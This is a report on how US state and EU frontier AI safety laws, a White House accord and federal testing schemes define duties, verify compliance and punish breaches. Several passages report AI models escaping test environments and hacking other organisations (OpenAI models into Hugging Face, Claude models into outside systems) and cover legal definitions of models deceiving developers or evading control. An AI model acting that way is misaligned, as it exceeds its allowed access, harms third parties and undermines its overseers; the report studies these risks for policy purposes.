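# How frontier AI safety laws measure compliance, who verifies it, and what follows from a breach

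## The laws on frontier AI safety and the four parts of an enforceable duty

Frontier AI safety laws put legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce comparable European Union rules since August 2026. The state laws aim to prevent very large harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out without supervision. They mostly work by requiring a company to publish a document describing how it manages those risks, and then to follow it.

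In the three US states, a developer's claim that a new model is safe enough to release is judged mostly against the safety document that the developer wrote itself, and the developer is the first to apply it. A state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own rules or makes a materially misleading statement about the risk. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly check by an outside auditor. None of the three states sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. In the European Union, a regulator can independently examine the developer's case that a model is safe enough to release.

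### Which models and which harms

The three states share one definition of a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a broad data set and can adapt to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

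A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must write and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

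Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold when Illinois passed its law in July 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' client notes. Mondaq cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so it covers more models. Under either system, only the developer knows exactly how many operations a model's training used. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people outside the company could verify which developers they cover.

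The harms are narrow too. A catastrophic risk, in all three states, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
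- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An incident must meet both the scale and the conduct requirements to fall under these laws. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the three kinds of conduct qualify the incident that causes the deaths or damage, although Mondaq's summary of the Act lists them as if any one were enough. Much of what people worry about with AI is therefore outside these laws. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not count, because no single incident would reach the threshold. Harm from information that anyone could already find elsewhere in much the same form would not count either.

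Developers must report critical safety incidents to the authorities. These include actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), also counts if someone dies or is injured as a result. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if it does this outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident does not require harm.

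### The laws and their dates

| Law | Enacted | Takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Requires a published frontier AI framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with a new state office that can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside compliance audit |
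| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 9, 2026 | SB 813 on January 1, 2027; AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors from January 1, 2029 | Set conditions for AI auditors, without requiring anyone to hire one |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | Duties from August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Puts safety duties on model developers, with the European Commission as regulator |

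In December 2026, only SB 53 and the EU rules bind developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. California's dates for auditors may change. Nine days after signing the two auditing laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

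New York's law has two versions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes how the governor signed the first in December 2025 and negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The amendment repealed the earlier text and replaced it with a new article, so summaries from 2025 describe provisions that are no longer in the law. Summaries also differ on when the Illinois governor signed that state's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7, while Mondaq gives July 6.

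No US federal statute sets such duties. One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the same subject, is still reworking it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Statutes, regulations, standards and promises

Arguments about AI safety rules often fail to distinguish between documents with very different legal force. A statute, such as SB 53, is a law that a legislature passes. Courts enforce it, and only the legislature can change it.

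A regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under a power granted by statute. It binds companies as firmly as a statute does, provided the agency stays within that power. (EU usage is different. The AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the EU's legislature passed it and it works like a statute.) New York grants much broader rulemaking power than California does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make whatever rules it needs to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's.

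New York's broader power does not require the office to specify how good a framework has to be. State Senator Gounardes has introduced a bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, that would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by July 1, 2028.

A technical standard is a detailed specification from an expert body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework, but doesn't name any standard that the developer has to meet. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers can follow it as one way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties.

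Frontier AI frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which a company could withdraw. The California Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks. The state laws now require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and an attorney general can sue if it does not. In California, the penalty can be up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

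### Four parts of a duty

A duty is enforceable in practice only if several pieces are in place together. There are four:

- The duty itself, meaning what the developer must do or must not do.
- The evaluation criterion, the stated test by which someone decides whether the developer has done it.
- The verifier, whoever applies that test, together with the evidence this person or body may see.
- The consequence, what follows if the developer fails.

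The EU's Euro 6 limit on car exhaust has all four parts. The maker of a diesel car has a duty to limit the car's nitrogen oxide emissions. The criterion is 80 milligrams per kilometer, measured while the car runs through a prescribed driving cycle. The verifier is a national approval authority, which relies on tests of a real car. If the car fails, the authority refuses approval and the maker cannot sell it.

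Without the 80-milligram limit, two honest engineers could disagree about whether a car was clean, and neither would be wrong. Buyers would have only the maker's word if there were no authority to check. The evidence matters as much as the authority. Volkswagen's diesels passed US laboratory tests for years because the company had programmed them to recognize the test and reduce their emissions during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

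Some duties in the AI laws are just as complete, but these tend to be administrative. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office, naming its owners and contacts. The office can check whether a current statement is on file and charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. There is no comparable test for whether the developer has reduced the risk of a catastrophe far enough.

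A duty can lack a penalty for some of the developers it covers. Every frontier developer in California, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The duty and its criterion are clear, and the Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports. But the civil penalty in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to report would break the law but face no penalty under the statute.

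*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify what the companies claim. The trust is clear in the statute, since the developer supplies most of the criterion. The power to verify is less clear, because although state officials receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, and the attorney general can sue, SB 53 gives no official a specific power to inspect a model or order a test of it.

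### Testing a model and auditing a company

The word "audit" causes much of the confusion in this debate, because people use it for two different activities. A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model a set of hard problems in virology and compare its answers with those of trained biologists, or spend a week trying to talk it into helping with an attack. (An "evaluation criterion" in the sense above is something else. It is the test for a legal duty, and a duty to publish a document has one too.)

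In a compliance audit, the auditor reads the law and the developer's framework, goes through records, interviews staff, and reports whether the developer did what both require. If the developer committed in its framework to run a virology test before every release, the auditor looks for evidence that someone ran the test and that the results reached the people who decided on the release. The auditor does not have to repeat the test or judge whether it was a good one.

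A developer could comply fully with its own undemanding framework and still release a dangerous model. Another could fail its audit because it never published the required documents, even though its model is harmless.

The Illinois law separates outside model evaluations from compliance audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the mitigations for them. A separate provision requires a yearly "independent audit of compliance", in which the auditor determines whether the developer substantially complied. Latham & Watkins accordingly call it a compliance audit. The statute does not support Mondaq's description of it as an examination of "model risks and mitigations", which would be a much bigger undertaking. The audit will probably still involve some technical judgment, because the statute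 requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

Descriptions of California's two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, similarly blur the difference between auditing compliance and assessing AI systems. Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the work more broadly as independent assessments of AI systems and models by independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as having the right expertise. An IVO may well test models, but the covered audit is about compliance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the laws by saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own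 homework", in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Where the relevant law is SB 53, however, a compliance audit would show only that the company met requirements it had largely set for itself.

Part of the trouble is that the umbrella terms cover so many activities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any work by outside parties to assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. It warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. That warning is about testing models. Compliance auditors have a different problem because their audits can be no more demanding than the rules they check against.

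Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at a Washington panel on December 1 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His members would bear the cost of strict audits, so he has an interest in making the question sound unsettled. It is already partly settled for compliance audits, because the standard is the statute and the company's own framework. He is right about model evaluations, since no state has set a result that a model must achieve.

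## What the state laws measure and what they leave to the developer

The three state laws require a document rather than a result that a model must achieve. Each requires, in nearly identical wording, that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. California's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten topics and requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. The developer supplies the answers, and the duty to comply makes them binding on that company alone.

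An outsider could check some of these laws' requirements using only dates and arithmetic, but the rest depend on definitions that the developer writes.

### Fixed numbers and dates

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large frontier developer | More than $500 million in the preceding year | Same | Same |
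| Scale of a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | Same | Same |
| Publication of a material change to the framework | Within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | Before or at release of a model | Same | Same |
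| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
| Keeping the full text of redacted documents | Five years | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
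| Disclosure statement on ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside compliance audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The California act, archived as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has the same figures for compute, revenue and harm as the New York and Illinois acts. Some summaries give different figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, lists a 100-person harm threshold and a test of $100 million in computing costs for New York. Both come from the New York text that the 2026 amendment repealed.

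Most of these numbers determine which companies the law covers or when a document is due. The casualty figure resembles a safety limit, but unlike a limit on car exhaust, it can only be applied to a forecast before release, because the deaths have not happened. The laws set the size of the harm but not its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two experts could agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 50 people and still disagree about whether that risk is material.

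The transparency report is easier to check. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish one by the time it releases a new model. The report must give seven basic facts, none of them about danger: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The laws set no length for these summaries and no minimum for outside involvement, so a developer could comply on that point by reporting that there was none. Only Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which is meant to help people verify claims about models.

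A developer can use a model inside the company without publishing a report, because internal use doesn't count as deployment. During that time the state receives only confidential summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, but the developer only has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, and how many it makes depends largely on its framework.

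Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028, but the General Assembly gave the transparency report no date of its own, so that duty seems to start with the Act in January 2027. For a year, large developers will have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They will probably use the framework they already have for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that both duties start in 2028, but the statute does not support a 2028 start for both.

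### What the developer defines

All ten framework topics leave decisions to the developer:

| Topic | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Which capabilities to test, how many levels to set, where each level lies and what evidence shows that a model has reached it |
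| Mitigations | Which safeguards follow from which test results |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | How good the safeguards must be, and how much internal use is "extensive" |
| Assessment by third parties | Whom to hire, for which models, and what they examine |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers a revision, and when a changed model is different enough to need a new transparency report |
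| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against, and how strongly |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| Risk from internal use | How to assess it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The developer's definitions also affect the fixed deadlines. A new transparency report is due when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. If a company's framework counts only a new training run from scratch, a year of monthly updates could make its model much more capable without requiring a second report.

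For some important terms, the state laws neither set a number nor tell the developer to supply a definition. The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework applies only to a "material" modification, and no state defines "material." A court would decide what it means only if an attorney general brought a case. Until then, the developer applies its own reading.

New York's wording is somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" it. A company could describe its approach to thresholds in a paragraph of general principles, but it would be harder to argue that the same paragraph describes in detail how the company handles them. New York's law still doesn't require developers to make better choices, only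 to describe their choices in more detail.

### Three developers and one capability

Three hypothetical companies each finish a model in the same month. Each runs the same trial, in which 100 volunteers with no training in biology try to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and experts mark the plans. Five volunteers produce a workable plan with ordinary internet access, and 30 do with the help of any one of the models.

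| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in its framework | 50 workable plans | 20 workable plans | 20 workable plans |
| Result | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| What it promised to do above the threshold | Add a filter that blocks such requests | Add the same filter | Add the same filter, and have an outside laboratory spend two weeks trying to defeat it |
| What it did | Released the model with no filter | Released the model with the filter | Released the model with the filter, without waiting for the laboratory |
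| Followed its framework? | Yes | Yes | No |

If all three published their documents honestly and on time, A and B complied with the law. C broke it, and could face a civil penalty, only because it made an extra promise that it did not keep. Yet C's model is as well protected as B's, and A's model poses more danger to the public than either of the others.

An attorney general who wanted to sue Company A would have two arguments, both difficult. The first is that the thresholds in a framework must serve to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and that a threshold of 50 plans out of 100 is too high to do that. But the statutes refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them. The second is that Company A misled the public if it described its model as posing no material risk. The company would answer that it believed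 this in good faith and had run a reasonable test.

Company C could also have avoided its violation by rewriting the framework. The 30-day deadline for publishing a change and its justification doesn't stop a developer from acting on the change first. The text seems to allow a company to drop a promise on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later, though any claim in the meantime to be following the published version would be false. The laws set no standard for the quality of the justification.

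Real thresholds are usually less precise than 20 plans out of 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability, as a key part of company frameworks. The frameworks it compares include Amazon's. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The threshold includes no success rate for "reliably" and no amount for "material". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that major developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

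### Which promises are binding

The duty to comply covers a company's "own frontier AI framework", and companies have some control over which document counts as that framework. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond what the law requires. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI similarly announced a *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework still guides its internal practice, including practices that go beyond current law.

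The two kinds of document can even define disaster differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both figures are far above the statutory ones. OpenAI added that its safeguards address many lesser harms too, and its newer framework uses California's definition.

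A company might stop making ambitious commitments if each one risked a lawsuit, which is a decent reason to keep a separate voluntary policy. But with two documents, a state can directly enforce only the one that the company wrote with enforcement in mind.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept even a published promise. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It considered this a violation of SB 53. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for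 extended periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI itself judged whether each condition was met. In that safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. It acknowledged that it also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

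The same problem came up in July over a much more serious event, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the definition covers previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that OpenAI did not directly answer the question. Nolan also describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, although the February article had treated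 the same commitments as binding under California law.

### False statements and redactions

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework. No frontier developer of any size may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Here too, only large developers can be fined. The text does not limit the ban to official documents, so it would presumably cover a blog post or an executive's interview. It could also cover claims about a voluntary policy. If OpenAI falsely claimed in public to be following its Preparedness Framework, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages risk, even though the policy is not its legal framework.

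All three states exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption probably protects a developer that tests its model carefully and reports that the model can't help a novice make a nerve agent, even if an outsider later proves the report wrong with a cleverer prompt. A developer that sincerely believed the same thing but never tested it would have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable. One that had seen contrary results and kept quiet about them would not meet the good-faith condition.

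The ban on false statements is easiest to enforce against specific claims. If a company reports that 5 volunteers produced workable plans and its records show 30, the statement is false. A claim such as "we apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" would be much harder to prove false, because proportionality is a matter of opinion.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit, filed on November 16, 2026, calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, with no mention of SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers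 business practices that break other statutes.

All three laws also let developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

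Some redactions are sensible, such as removing a list of the virology questions that a model answers well, which would be useful to an attacker. But a developer could use the same reasoning to redact the exact threshold and the test score, the two facts an outsider would need to check whether a model had crossed that threshold. No state requires an official to approve a redaction in advance, though Illinois gives its compliance auditor the unredacted documents.

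### Illinois Section 17 and a federal substitute

Like California, New York lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting. A developer that used this option would still have to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements.

Section 17 of the Illinois law covers far more than the equivalent provisions in the other two states. A developer that follows a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document is "deemed in compliance with this Act", including the framework duty. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Section 17 as similar to the other two provisions with one condition added, but that description omits the largest difference, which is scope.

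To qualify, a federal document must:

- set requirements for incident reporting at least roughly as strict as those of Illinois, although the reports need not go to Illinois
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act
- require independent audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least roughly as strict as those of Illinois

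None of these conditions expressly requires a published framework, a transparency report or a ban on false statements. The state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, would decide whether a federal rule without them was "substantially equivalent". The agency can make a designation by posting it on its website, but California and New York would have to adopt a regulation.

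Section 17 could make the Illinois law weaker or stronger, depending on what the federal government writes. A developer that opts in to a federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the Illinois Act. If a federal agency published guidance with a measurable limit on what a model may do, Illinois could therefore enforce that limit against any company that had chosen to follow the guidance, even if the guidance had no legal force of its own. A vague federal standard would instead let companies out of promises they had made in their frameworks. The Act offers some protection against that, because a developer counts as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Illinois could argue that the phrase excuses a company only from duties the standard also covers. For now the question is hypothetical, since no federal statute requires audits of this kind.

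### Why the states left the thresholds open

One reason for the states to let developers write so much of the standard is that developers know more. They have the models, the unpublished test results and the people who built the safeguards. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others argues that SB 53 uses this expertise while producing evidence for later laws, and that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work.

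Fixed rules also age quickly in this field. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, he warned that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53). Later events support his point. According to the Carnegie paper, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. A cybersecurity test that legislators had written into the 2025 law might well have been too easy by 2026, whereas a company can revise its framework in a day.

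Anthropic argues more modestly that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments when competition gets tougher. As a developer subject to the law, Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, but its point is fair because the law requires developers to publish and justify changes.

The main objection is that the design rewards vague promises, because a company can dispute what a general commitment requires more easily than a specific one. Company C would have been better off promising less, and OpenAI's defense in February relied partly on its own loose wording. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 amounted to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports,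 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

There is little sign so far that the laws have made frameworks vaguer overall. The Future of Life Institute found that five major developers published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though it judged that they had "weak teeth". Some companies probably include more detail for the sake of their reputations. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law should require more detail about tests and safeguards.

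The arguments about expertise and aging are good reasons for a legislature not to choose the threshold itself, but much weaker reasons to let a company avoid choosing one. A state could let the developer choose its own test and passing score, and still require it to state both clearly enough that an outsider with the results could tell whether the model had passed. New York comes closest to this, because its law requires detail and gives an office the power to write rules. In California, no agency has a general power to set the level of detail, so a court would have to decide how vague a framework can be before it stops being the "compliant document" that SB 53 requires.

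## Oversight where no law sets the measure

No US federal statute requires a developer to write a safety framework, test a model or hire an auditor. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and outside researchers score how well the companies keep their promises and publish the results. These agreements and scores, along with the companies' own frameworks, take the place of a legal standard at the federal level.

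### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission.

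Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for alignment (whether they behave as intended). It must also make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
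3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and other regulated businesses have used this arrangement for years, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. But the accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

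Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". It's hard to see how they would do that, because they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but not to show each other their audit reports.

The accord's criterion is also weak. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company that planned one easy test for each model and ran it every time would meet the criterion.

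On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

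Oddly, under these dates a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee could then hold its first review without an audit report.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord describes a check of the company's controls, which is close to a compliance audit. But Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models. A company could satisfy one description without satisfying the other.

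### The federal testing scheme

The accord came almost four months after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) on June 2, 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The state laws use training compute instead, so a model could be covered under one definition and not the other.

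The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme with three options for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. The designation carries no duties under the order. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licensing or approval of new models.

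This is the closest the federal government has come to setting a measure of its own. An expert agency, not the developer, sets the threshold. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help a novice make a virus would not make a model "covered". Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy in June as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety concerns.

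The scheme's rules are also secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished them by the August 1 deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House called companies in for a briefing. At the briefing, officials said they would not publish the scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not join a scheme they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

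The White House still had not released the document in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

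Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the rules on how a company joins or what happens after a test. Thierer's description is hard to reconcile with the order's text, which excludes mandatory licensing. But while the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much pressure companies are under to take part.

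The Commerce Department runs separate voluntary tests through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also examines biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the center access to models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists these five companies as all the major US developers, omitting Meta. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by that month, including some of unreleased models.

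That is a substantial amount of testing for a body with no permanent legal standing. Such a body is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

### Scores from outside researchers

When the government has not stated a criterion, researchers can write one and score companies against it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the eight voluntary commitments the Biden White House obtained from July 2023 onward. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions.

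The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The scores are based only on what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so they are now out of date. Before this study, the fullest account was a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, based largely on what six of the companies told the magazine.

The researchers had to define most of what counted as meeting a commitment. For the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, they gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Even with criteria like these, the two people who separately scored each company disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, which the group then settled.

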